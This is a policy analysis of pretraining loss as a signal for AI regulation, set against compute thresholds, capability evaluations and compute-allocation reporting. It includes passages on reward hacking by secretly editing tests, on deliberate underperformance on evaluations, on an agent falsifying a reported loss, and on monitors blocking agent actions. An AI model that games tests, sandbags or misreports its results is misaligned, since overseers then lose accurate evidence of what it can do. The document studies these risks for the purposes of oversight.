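Pachocki would reply that reinforcement learning mostly harnesses intelligence that comes from pretraining. There is good reason to think the two work together, because reinforcement learning reinforces a model's successful attempts, so the model must sometimes succeed before it can learn much. If a model gets 64 attempts at each problem and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt, it will solve about 6% of the problems at least once. If a better base model raises that chance to 1 in 100, it will solve about 47%, which gives the same reinforcement learning many more successes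 to build on.

On this view, a large fall in loss is a warning of what post-training may soon achieve, even if the base model itself isn't impressive. Anthropic's unreleased model from November fits this view. 机器之心 describes a large drop in its loss and a much higher capability score than Fable 5.2's. One model is weak evidence, though, and Anthropic may have improved its post-training at the same time.

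It is harder to say how much more post-training can improve the base models companies already have. Larsen and colleagues are unsure how heavily further progress depends on better pretraining. If they are right that today's base models could be enough to build a superhuman AI researcher, the most important advance could come without any fall in pretraining loss.

Pachocki acknowledges that pretraining loss misses progress made outside pretraining, which Larsen and colleagues list among the four difficulties he names. His proposed limits would also use other measurements. Kaplan's examples therefore count against using loss alone, which Pachocki doesn't recommend.

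Loss also looked more useful in 2026 than it had a year earlier. OpenAI's loss fell sharply, which Raschka took as rare confirmation from a closed lab that pretraining was still improving. But this time the capability indexes showed no matching break in trend. METR's researchers suggest that OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their ability comes from a better base model and how much from using extra output tokens well. Techkoll explains that both the Epoch index and METR's index let models use output tokens flexibly, so scores could keep rising at about the same pace while the main source of progress changed.

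This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why the two kinds of measurement gave such different signals. In 2024, a regulator would have seen OpenAI's acceleration in the capability index but not in loss, while in 2026 it would have seen an acceleration only in loss.

### An earlier warning about rules built on pretraining

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws for advanced AI could become outdated if progress stopped depending on pretraining. Lawmakers had based nearly every major rule, in force or in draft, on the assumption that companies improved their models mainly by pretraining them with more compute and data. This assumption had been convenient for governments because few companies could afford the largest runs, officials could identify those companies by the resources they used, and scaling laws gave a rough idea of what each run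 would produce.

By early 2025, several leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs. Some researchers blamed a shortage of good training text. Caputo cites an estimate that the world's stock was about 300 trillion tokens, and notes that companies already seemed to be struggling even though leading models used only about 15 trillion. He defines the "pretraining frontier" as the highest level of capability that companies can reach by scaling up pretraining alone with the resources they have. If companies moved beyond that frontier by other methods, he expected more of them to build advanced models in more varied ways, which would make it harder for regulators to know where to look.

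He was mainly concerned with compute thresholds, but much of his argument applies to loss too. He also pointed out that the EU's AI Act regulates "models", while "systems" and "agents" may be becoming more important sources of risk. A base model's loss is an even narrower basis for regulation, because it measures an unfinished model without its tools.

The fall in loss in 2026 shows that pretraining could still produce progress. But Caputo's warning fits what happened at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025, when, in Mowshowitz's reading, almost all the progress came from post-training. Pretraining then became important again within months. The EU took more than three years to turn its 2021 proposal for the AI Act into law, so lawmakers can't expect to keep up by rewriting the rules each time the main source of progress changes. Collecting information about both pretraining and post-training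 from the start would be safer.

### Would companies shift their effort to reinforcement learning?

Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss could change how companies develop AI. Companies that couldn't improve their base models would have spare staff and computing power, and reinforcement learning would be an obvious use for both. Faisal reports Kaplan's concern that companies might combine smaller pretrained models with more post-training, which could be less safe.

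Reinforcement learning is dangerous when it rewards the wrong behavior. Developers train models in environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks. Suppose the task is to fix a program, and the model is rewarded when all the tests pass. A model that secretly changes the tests gets the same reward as one that fixes the program, so training can make cheating more common. Anthropic has thousands of environments, and *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*, from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), reports that the company has evidence of flawed ones contributing to some recent incidents.

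That makes Kaplan's concern plausible, but it doesn't show how much riskier a given amount of extra reinforcement learning would be. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, partly because discussion still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. Better pretraining also has risks. Models with lower loss are better at reasoning without writing out the steps, so a company that avoided reinforcement learning by improving its base models might end up with models that are harder to monitor. A limit that also covered post-training would give companies less reason to switch between pretraining and post-training.

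The objection is much weaker if companies must report their loss but face no limit on it. A company that reports a low loss can still train, use and sell the model. Reporting takes some staff time and may lead to awkward questions, but few companies would give up a better base model to avoid that.

The incentive to favor reinforcement learning over pretraining would grow if reports had heavier consequences. If a report of unusually low loss led to a two-month review before staff could use the model, but a similar gain from reinforcement learning led to no review, companies would have a good reason to prefer reinforcement learning, even though the law set no limit. They might also prefer it if they expected the government to turn the reporting level into a cap later. A regulator could reduce the incentive by asking the same questions about any large gain in capability, whether it came from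 pretraining or post-training.

Reporting could also distort the regulator's priorities. Officials who receive precise loss figures every few months but hear almost nothing about reinforcement learning may come to think that the danger comes from pretraining.

### What could companies report about post-training?

A company can run new reinforcement learning on an old base model. OpenAI seems to have done something like this with o1 and o3, so a rule requiring reports only on new pretraining runs might have produced no report on either. Companies would have to report large post-training runs separately.

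Companies could also report the compute used for reinforcement learning, which they already know and can estimate before the run. In a typical run, the model generates many attempts at each problem and then trains on them, so regulators would need to define carefully which compute counts. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six more. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters makes 64 attempts at each of a million problems, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. The whole run would take about 5 × 10^23 FLOPs, and a company that counted only the training step would omit a quarter of that. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOPs, so reinforcement learning would add less than 6% to the pretraining compute.

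If the next report showed that share rising from 6% to 60%, the regulator would have reason to ask what the company expected to gain. The regulator couldn't tell from the share alone, because a model can learn far more from well-designed environments than from poor ones with the same compute.

Scores on fixed tasks show the results of later training more directly. A company could test each model on the same tasks with the same tools, once after light post-training and again when the model is finished. The difference would roughly measure what the rest of post-training added. The company could also repeat the tests with different limits on how much the model may write. Suppose two models have the same loss and both solve 30% of the tasks when limited to 1,000 tokens, but with 100,000 tokens the older model solves 40% and the newer one 70%. The newer model is much better at using extra reasoning,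 the ability that METR's researchers think loss fails to capture. Caputo likewise suggests that governments monitor the compute companies use to run their models, along with data and new algorithms.

Fixed tasks become less useful over time because models eventually solve nearly all of them and the answers can leak into training data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A regulator would need to add harder tasks regularly and run the old and new sets side by side for a while to tell a change in the models from a change in the test.

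Companies could also report reward curves, which plot a model's average reward during reinforcement learning, but an outsider would find them much harder to interpret than loss curves. Loss has a fixed definition, whereas a company can define reward however it likes and can change the tasks during the run. Suppose a model's success rate on a set of coding problems rises from 40% to 60%, and the company then replaces the problems with harder ones. The rate drops to 45%, so the curve falls although the model has improved. Reward can also rise without any improvement in the work if the model exploits a flaw in the scoring.

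A reward curve would be more informative if the company measured it on environments that it kept unchanged and never used for training. The regulator could also ask for independent reviewers to check a sample of the results. If the automatic scoring accepted 90% of a model's solutions but careful reviewers accepted only 70%, the model would probably be exploiting flaws in the scoring. A growing gap would be a warning sign of behaviour that neither pretraining loss nor a higher capability score would reveal.

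## How does loss compare with training compute and capability evaluations as a signal?

Training compute is the easiest of the three signals for outsiders to check, and capability evaluations come closest to measuring danger. The main advantage of loss is that it shows early when pretraining methods have improved, and such improvements have weakened the compute thresholds governments already use.

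| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it is available | Before the run, from the company's plan | As a forecast before the run, then as a measurement during it | Mostly after some post-training |
| Link to harm | Weak | Fairly good for overall capability, poor for particular dangers | Closest, because evaluators can test dangerous tasks |
| Response to better methods | None; a company may even need less compute | Falls when pretraining improves, but misses post-training | Scores rise whatever the cause |
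| Outside checking | Possible from chip and cloud records | Requires the model and the test text | Requires the model and skilled testers |
| Comparability between companies | Good, if everyone counts the same way | Poor, unless everyone uses the same text | Good, if tasks, tools and attempts match |
| Cost of measuring | Very low | Low | High |
| Commercial sensitivity | Moderate | High | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones |

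### Compute as a first filter

A regulator can't examine every AI model, so it needs an easy way to pick out the few that deserve attention. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the most suitable measure for this. A company can estimate it before training starts. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, needed about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

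Outsiders can check a company's reported training compute because large runs need a lot of hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A run of 10^26 operations would need more than 30,000 of these chips for four months, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud provider could confirm that a customer had used that much computing power without learning how the customer's model works.

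Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to evade, since a company that uses less compute will usually get a weaker model. Compute also costs money, so a threshold mostly burdens companies that can afford the paperwork.

The main weakness of loss as a signal is its indirect link to harm. Heim and Koessler's case for using compute is that more compute lowers loss, lower loss tends to bring more capability, and a more capable model can do more damage. Loss is one step closer to harm than compute in that argument. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy and would use it only to decide which models get a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments would then help decide what safeguards a model needs.

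The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold later that year in its AI safety law, SB 53. The training compute of Llama 3.1 405B falls between the European and Californian thresholds.

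### How better methods have weakened the thresholds

Heim and Koessler knew that better methods would let companies build equally capable models with less compute, but they thought the link between compute and risk might weaken gradually. They were replying partly to the researcher Sara Hooker, who had warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete.

The rate of improvement now looks closer to Hooker's warning. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on one scale and estimated how much less compute a given level of capability needs each year. They found a gain in efficiency of about six times a year. At that rate, what took 10^26 operations takes

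10^26 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

a year later, and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. A model at the Californian level could be matched by one below the European level after only 15 months or so.

The sixfold gain is an average, and a developer with a modest budget might get less, because some of the methods Davidson describes help mainly in large runs.

Anthropic has since provided more direct evidence. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan revealed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many had used "considerably less", and says the company later confirmed that the figure includes post-training.

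backslashN considers this bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If frontier models need less compute than governments assumed, a secret project could build one on hardware that nobody is watching.

Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, is less pessimistic. He notes that Kaplan wrote "most", so the strongest Claude models may have used more compute. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. On those figures, matching it would now take about 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold. If he is right, the threshold still covers the best models, but after another threefold gain in efficiency, a model as good as Fable 5 would fall well below it.

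Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Outsiders can verify compute if the company or its cloud provider shows them records, but they evidently can't estimate it reliably from public information.

Lawmakers could respond by lowering the thresholds, but to keep up with a sixfold yearly gain, the EU would have to cut its threshold from 10^25 to about 2.8 × 10^23 within two years. Heim and Koessler foresaw that a lower threshold would cover developers with less money and make oversight more expensive, and that many of the additional models would pose little risk.

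### Why loss registers what compute misses

Training compute measures how much computation a company uses to train a model, while loss measures how well the resulting model predicts data. Suppose a company's training methods become six times as efficient in a year. The loss figures below are invented.

| Run | Training compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's methods | 1.0 × 10^26 | 0.80 |
| This year's methods, small run | 1.7 × 10^25 | 0.80 |
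| This year's methods, large run | 1.0 × 10^26 | 0.76 |

A regulator that saw only compute would think the small run was much less important than last year's, although both produced equally good base models. It would also see no difference between the two large runs. If it also had the loss figures, it could avoid both mistakes.

Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. They consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. For pretraining, a regulator could estimate it by comparing the new model's loss with the company's old scaling law. In the table, the last run has an effective compute of about 6 × 10^26 by last year's standard.

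Ho and colleagues measured their sixfold gain using benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training, so pretraining loss doesn't capture all of it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. They still recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. That was reasonable in 2024, but it is harder to defend now that companies do large amounts of reinforcement learning. The recitals of the EU's law instead suggest counting the compute used for everything that improves a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

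A regulator would still need compute, or something similar, to decide who has to report loss. Developers can work out whether a planned run exceeds a set number of operations. They can't tell whether their loss is low enough to matter until someone specifies the test text, and a small developer may never have measured its loss on that text. A regulator could use a compute threshold well below the frontier to decide which companies report, then use their loss figures to identify which of them had made unusual progress. This would miss a developer that built a strong model below the threshold, which Magic's low-compute training run suggests may become possible.

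Loss and compute figures are also more commercially sensitive together than apart. A competitor can learn from compute how much a company spent and from loss how good the result was, but it needs both to see how efficient the company's methods are.

### What evaluations add

Unlike loss, evaluations can show, for example, whether a model can break into a particular kind of system or help a novice follow a laboratory protocol. Evaluators test the finished model with its tools, so their results include gains from reinforcement learning. They can also test the safeguards, for example by trying to get the model to help with an attack it should refuse.

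Evaluation results are also easier to act on. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or chemical weapons. If a test shows that a model has reached that level, the company already knows what it has to do next. There is no comparable agreement on what should follow a loss of 0.70.

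Capability evaluations require a model that can follow instructions and use tools, so the most informative results arrive after pretraining and often after much of post-training. Heim and Koessler rule out evaluations as a first filter for this reason. A company can test partly trained models earlier, but a poor score may only mean that the company hasn't yet trained the model to apply what it learned in pretraining.

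Good evaluations are also expensive. METR hired programmers and timed them to learn how long its test tasks take people, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took about eight hours. Costs rise as models improve, because evaluators need longer tasks. Timing three programmers on each of 50 week-long tasks would take about 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

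Measuring loss takes very little compute by comparison. Running ten million tokens through a model that uses a trillion parameters per token takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, one five-millionth of a training run of 10^26 operations.

Evaluations also become less useful as models improve. Ho and colleagues built their common scale because models max out most benchmarks within years or even months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one that lasted 15 months. Lorica thinks loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss cannot fall below a certain floor, but no company has published evidence that its models have reached it.

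Loss is also an imperfect measure of capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good scale on which each point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. His argument applies to loss as well as to benchmarks. A 0.02 drop in loss always means the same improvement in predicting a given text, but it may bring a dramatic new ability at one level of loss and very little at another.

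Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Pachocki expects this to happen more often as loss falls. A model that fails a hacking test may be unable to do the task, may have lacked the right tools, or may have done badly on purpose. A regulator that sees only the score can't tell which. High scores are therefore better evidence of ability than low scores are of inability, as long as the model didn't cheat.

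Companies also have to interpret the results under pressure to release. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under its existing safety level, but he thought the company's process for making such decisions was breaking down and was not on track to reliably reach the right answer for Opus 5.

### Is loss harder for a model to fake?

Base-model loss seems much harder for a model to fake than a test result, because the company measures it without asking the model to do anything. To appear weaker, the model would have to assign lower probabilities to the correct tokens.

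A model could raise its average loss from 0.76 to 0.78 by dividing the probability of the correct token by about 7.4 on one of every 100 tokens and leaving its other predictions unchanged. But if it made the same mistakes in training, gradient descent would correct them. It would have to make them only on the test text, which is usually similar to some of the training text, so the model would have little to distinguish the two.

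A company could look for this kind of deception by measuring loss on each new batch of training text just before the model learns from it, then comparing that with loss on the test text. The two should be close if the batch contains similar material. A much higher loss on the test text would need an explanation, though a harmless difference between the texts would be more likely than deception.

The argument is weaker if a company resumes pretraining on a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning. Such a model may understand what a test is and have learned goals that give it a reason to do badly on one. An AI agent could also falsify the figure without changing any predictions if the company let it measure the loss and report the result. This is a realistic concern at companies where AI does much of the research, so a person or a separate system should repeat the measurement.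 None of this prevents a company from manipulating its own figure, which is a separate verification problem.

Loss can help reveal when an evaluation understates a model's abilities, although even an accurately reported loss figure doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. Suppose a company's new model has a loss of 0.74, and results from earlier models suggest it should solve about 60% of a set of security tasks, but it solves only 35%. The company may have done the post-training badly, the testing software may have failed, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Evaluators could briefly train a copy of the model on correct solutions to similar tasks. If its score jumped to 60% after a few examples, the model probably already had the ability.

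This works only if the forecast is reliable, and forecasts for single tasks often aren't. A mismatch across many tasks would be more convincing than on one.

### Reporting how companies use their compute

Some researchers would rather know what companies do with their computing power than how well their base models predict text. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company regularly publish how it divides its compute among different activities, with an outside auditor to verify the figures. The process has four steps:

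1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, when it ran, and what code or model it used.
2. It converts the different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into those that could improve AI capabilities and those that couldn't, using both AI and human reviewers.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of some randomly chosen projects that it counted as not improving capabilities.
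4. The auditor checks the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that isn't slowing down devotes 66% of its compute to capabilities and 19% to serving customers. (The 66% includes 2% for customer use that the company later trains on.) If the company slowed down, those shares might change to 20% and 51%. Dean and Larsen want companies to make such a shift, which would limit development, but companies could disclose their shares without making it. They could also send them to a regulator in confidence.

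Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of restricting AI research depends on verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute. Without them, a company could follow the rules on the computers that inspectors know about and break them on others. For example, it could use undeclared hardware to train a model past a loss limit. A regulator that only collects loss figures has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it needs a way to know that companies have reported every large run.

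It is hard to decide what counts as capabilities work. For example, a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably might improve both its safety and its usefulness. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little, because companies will have an incentive to relabel capabilities work as something else. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

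That last choice makes sense for a limit but leaves a gap in a warning system. Researchers might discover a much better pretraining method in small experiments that barely affect the company's compute shares. The discovery would show up in a new scaling law and in the forecast loss of the next model.

Compute shares, like thresholds, also miss gains in efficiency. A company that cut its capabilities share from 66% to 20% would be using 3.3 times less compute for that work. If its methods kept becoming six times as efficient each year, they would make up the difference in about eight months. It would probably take longer, because researchers with less compute would find improvements more slowly. The shares alone wouldn't show how much longer, but loss would partly show it.

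Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try hard to cheat. A company might rent computers elsewhere or mislabel its research. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even against determined cheating.

Politicians have already taken up the idea of tracking compute by activity. In December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would cap the share of computing power that the largest AI companies can devote to recursive self-improvement. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* reports that the bill would cover the five fastest-moving companies and require independent verification of their monthly safety reports. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Officials couldn't enforce the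 caps without the kind of figures that Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose.

### Anthropic's measures of its own research

Anthropic's three measurements from September 2026 (the share of its research done by AI, its compute allocation, and oversight of its AI agents) could help a regulator understand why loss is falling.

Anthropic measured AI's share of its research using about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). It grouped the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully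 autonomously.

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a striking warning sign, and loss doesn't measure it directly. But unlike loss, the ratings depend on judgment. Claude rated its own role in Anthropic's research, and a different rater might draw a different line between collaborating and leading. Another company could use different task categories and get a very different percentage for similar work.

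The AI-led share would be most useful alongside loss, for instance in explaining a break like OpenAI's in 2026. If a company's share rose sharply and its loss then began to fall faster at the same compute, a regulator would have some evidence that AI was speeding up pretraining research, and could ask which improvements had come from AI. If loss fell faster while the share stayed the same, a backlog of human research or a larger training run would be a more likely explanation.

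The oversight figures are harder to interpret. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August and that its real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Roughly 50 of those transcripts go to human reviewers. A fall in the number of blocked actions could mean that the agents were behaving better or that the monitor was missing more. To tell the difference, a regulator would need to know how often the monitor catches bad behaviour that testers have planted.

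EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in one week of July, and AI-driven research used about 12%. In Dean and Larsen's example, research that doesn't improve capabilities uses 4% of all the company's compute, which is about 6% of its research compute. A reporting rule would therefore have to specify whether to report shares of total compute or of research compute. Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share doesn't necessarily mean that few people work on it.

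Detailed evidence about AI's role in research may be even more sensitive than loss. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A regulator with the same access would face that uncertainty too, and comparing the evidence with loss figures might help resolve some of it.

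## Could a regulator compare loss figures across companies and check them?

A regulator can't usefully compare the loss figures that companies publish today, but it could compare results from a test that every company runs in the same way. Checking those results is harder, because a company can make its loss look worse without making its products worse. How thorough the checks need to be depends on what a company could gain from a misleading figure.

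### Why two companies' figures don't match

Loss is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 had about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A larger vocabulary means fewer but harder predictions on the same text. Two models of identical capacity can therefore have very different losses, as O'Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*.

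If the word "return" is a single token and a model gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is 1.39. Another company's tokenizer might split the word into "ret" and "urn". Its model gives "ret" a probability of 0.26 and then gives "urn" a probability of 0.96. The product is also about 0.25, so both models predicted the word equally well. But the second model's average loss per token is only 0.69, because the easy second half counts as a separate prediction.

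The same thing happens over a whole file. In this invented example, two models give a file of computer code the same overall probability.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the file | 12,000 bytes | 12,000 bytes |
| Number of tokens | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Total of −ln p | 2,880 | 2,880 |
| Loss per token | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Bits per byte | 0.346 | 0.346 |

Model A looks much better per token, but the last row shows that the models are equally good. Bits per byte measures how many binary digits a compressor built from the model would need for each byte of the original text:

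bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (0.693 × number of bytes)

A byte is eight binary digits, so either model could compress this file to about 4% of its size. The conversion is almost exact, leaving out only the small probability a model assigns to spelling the same text with an unusual sequence of tokens.

Bits per byte wouldn't make OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures comparable, however, because the companies tested their models on different code. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 is a perplexity of about 2.14, and Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 is a perplexity of about 1.27. This gap is much bigger than the 21.6% that Taylor and McCoy found a change of tokens could cause. Unless Anthropic's model is far better, most of the gap probably comes from the test text or how each company ran the test.

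Some codebases contain a lot of repetitive text, such as licence notices and machine-generated files, which a good model predicts almost perfectly. A model with a loss of 0.05 on this text and 1.0 on everything else would average 0.715 on a codebase that is 30% repetitive and 0.43 on one that is 60% repetitive.

Loss also depends on the length of the test passages, because a model predicts a document better once it has read more of it. A model might average a loss of 1.5 over the first 500 tokens of a passage and 0.7 after that. Its overall loss would be 0.90 if the company cut the test text into passages of 2,000 tokens, and 0.72 if it used passages of 20,000 tokens.

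Formatting can also change the loss figure. Some developers might put each file's name above its contents in the training data, and their models would then predict code better if the test files also began with their names. Even switching from tabs to spaces could change the figure.

### A shared test

Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset for all the frontier companies "pretty easily". Companies would also have to follow the same procedure, which might work like this:

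1. The company saves a copy of the base model before post-training begins.
2. An evaluator supplies the documents, with fixed rules for headings, for the breaks between documents and for how much preceding text the model sees.
3. The company's software splits the documents into tokens, and the model gives a probability to each correct next token. The model doesn't write anything.
4. The software adds up −ln p for each document and returns the totals.
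5. The evaluator converts the totals to bits per byte, with separate results for code, prose and other kinds of text.

The company wouldn't have to explain how its model or tokenizer works. One company may train mostly on code and another on a broader mix, so how their average losses compare would depend on how much code was in the test. Separate results for code and other text would help.

Where to run the test is less obvious. An evaluator that used its own computers would need a copy of the model's weights, which would be a target for theft. If it sent the documents to the company instead, the company would have a copy of the test. As a reasonable compromise, the evaluator could bring the documents to the company, run the test on an isolated machine and delete the documents afterwards.

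The documents have to stay secret because a model that trains on them may memorise them. If 2% of the test text leaked and a model predicted that part perfectly, its loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.784 without any improvement in the model. At OpenAI's pace before 2026, a drop of that size represents almost nine months of progress. A leak would therefore tend to cause a false alarm. That is better than missing a powerful model, but officials would soon stop trusting a test that kept producing false alarms.

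The evaluator could detect leaks by holding back some documents of the same kind. If a new model's loss fell by 0.05 on the documents already used but by only 0.02 on those held back, some of the used documents had probably leaked.

The evaluator should test each new generation of models on some documents that no company has had a chance to train on. gw estimates that OpenAI's large pretraining efforts came five to six months apart, which suggests replacing part of the test set about twice a year. The evaluator would also have to test older base models on the new documents to tell whether a change in loss came from the model or the text, so companies would need to keep those older models.

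Finding suitable text could become difficult. The evaluator could buy private code and unpublished reports, or use documents written after a model's training data ends. But AI may have written some of the newer material. If one company's model generated it, that company's next model would probably predict it better than a competitor's would, making the comparison unfair.

Staff would cost much more than computing. Testing ten models, each with a trillion parameters, on ten million tokens apiece would take one A100 chip about a week at full speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $340, or perhaps $1,000 at a realistic speed. A team of five to find the text, protect it and visit the companies would cost $1.5 million a year, at $300,000 each including overheads.

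### Comparing each company only with its own past

A regulator could start without a shared test by comparing each new model only with the same company's earlier ones, which is all Mowshowitz asks for at first. This would not show which company was ahead, and a new company would have no earlier models to compare with. An established company's losses would also stop being comparable if it changed tokenizers, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The company would then have to report the old models' losses in bits per byte or measure them again.

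Davidson's comparison with a company's old scaling law would let the regulator compare companies' pace of progress without a shared test text. If one company's old methods would have needed four times as much compute to match its new model, and another's twice as much, the first has probably improved its pretraining methods more. These estimates can be wrong and depend somewhat on the test text, but they put the companies on roughly the same scale, unlike raw losses.

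Tracking each company's loss figures separately may be enough for an early warning. If the regulator mainly wants to know when to ask questions, a sudden change at one company is useful even if nobody can rank its model against the others. A common loss limit would need a shared test, because a loss of 0.70 means something different for each company.

### How to report a worse loss without a weaker model

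Kaplan's objection to a loss limit is that companies could easily get around it. 机器之心 lists several ways he thinks a developer could raise its pretraining loss without weakening the finished model:

- It could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, for example by measuring the base model first and lowering the rate later.
- It could add other training objectives, so that the model no longer learns only to predict the next token.
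- It could use text diffusion, in which a model gradually fills in or corrects a whole passage. Such a model doesn't directly produce the next-token probabilities that loss requires.
- It could let the format of the test text drift away from the format of the training data.

Kaplan also suggests that a developer could move some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage. The model would learn just as much, but the pretraining loss would not reflect what it learned in that stage.

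Manipulating its loss figures wouldn't cost the company much, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks capability scores are harder to manipulate. To look weaker on those, a company must either make its product worse, which hurts its business, or lie about the results, which an auditor is more likely to catch.

Larsen and colleagues also say companies could game perplexity, though less easily than a promise to write a good safety case, because perplexity is a concrete number. They expect that someone would notice blatant cheating and that developers could then improve the standard. But they point out that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have a good technical reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and doing so could also raise its loss. An auditor who read the code would see that choice but might not know the reason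 for it.

A company would have to lower the typical probability of the correct token by only about 2% to turn a true loss of 0.69 into a reported 0.71.

### Does it matter if the report has no penalty attached?

Companies would have much less reason to manipulate their loss if the figure they reported didn't affect whether they could keep training and using a model. They also need an accurate figure to predict how their own models will perform. If a company gave the regulator a different figure from the one its researchers used, its own records would be evidence against it.

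A regulator could ask for the same loss figure that a company's researchers use to plan the next model, which the company needs to be accurate. Honest mistakes, such as using the wrong version of the test text, would then be a bigger problem than fraud. A company might still mislead the regulator to avoid questions, protect its methods from a possible leak, or keep its reported loss high in case the government later introduced a limit.

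Attaching a penalty would change the incentives. If a loss below 0.70 meant that staff had to wait two months before using the model, that 2% distortion could let the company avoid the wait. Its researchers might also move to another internal measure and stop caring about loss. The reported loss could then become misleading without anyone lying, and asking for the figure they used would no longer help.

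An auditor could make manipulation harder by measuring several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and using the lowest loss. It could also briefly train a copy of the base model on standard next-token prediction, with a falling learning rate, before measuring it. For a model that uses a trillion parameters per token, training on ten billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 operations, or 0.06% of a training run of 10^26 operations. The extra training should undo some tricks, such as measuring the model before lowering the learning rate. Larsen and colleagues worry that a company could also train on data that raises loss in a way further training can't easily reverse.

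If a regulator used the same reports for early warning and for penalties, it might gain the power to delay a dangerous model but lose its most reliable record of how fast models are improving.

### Signed records and saved checkpoints

Even a report that carries no penalty needs some checking. The simplest method uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a completely different code. At each checkpoint, the company would hash the model's weights, digitally sign the hash together with the reported loss, and send both to the regulator. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it prevents the company from swapping in a different model later.

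An outsider could then choose some checkpoints at random, confirm that the files match their hashes and measure the loss again. If a company reported 50 checkpoints and gave false losses for five of them, testing ten would have a 69% chance of catching at least one, and testing twenty would have a 93% chance. Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 50 checkpoints would need about 100.

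A signature shows who made a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true or that the company trained the model as described. A company could submit a real but deliberately inferior model and keep a better one elsewhere.

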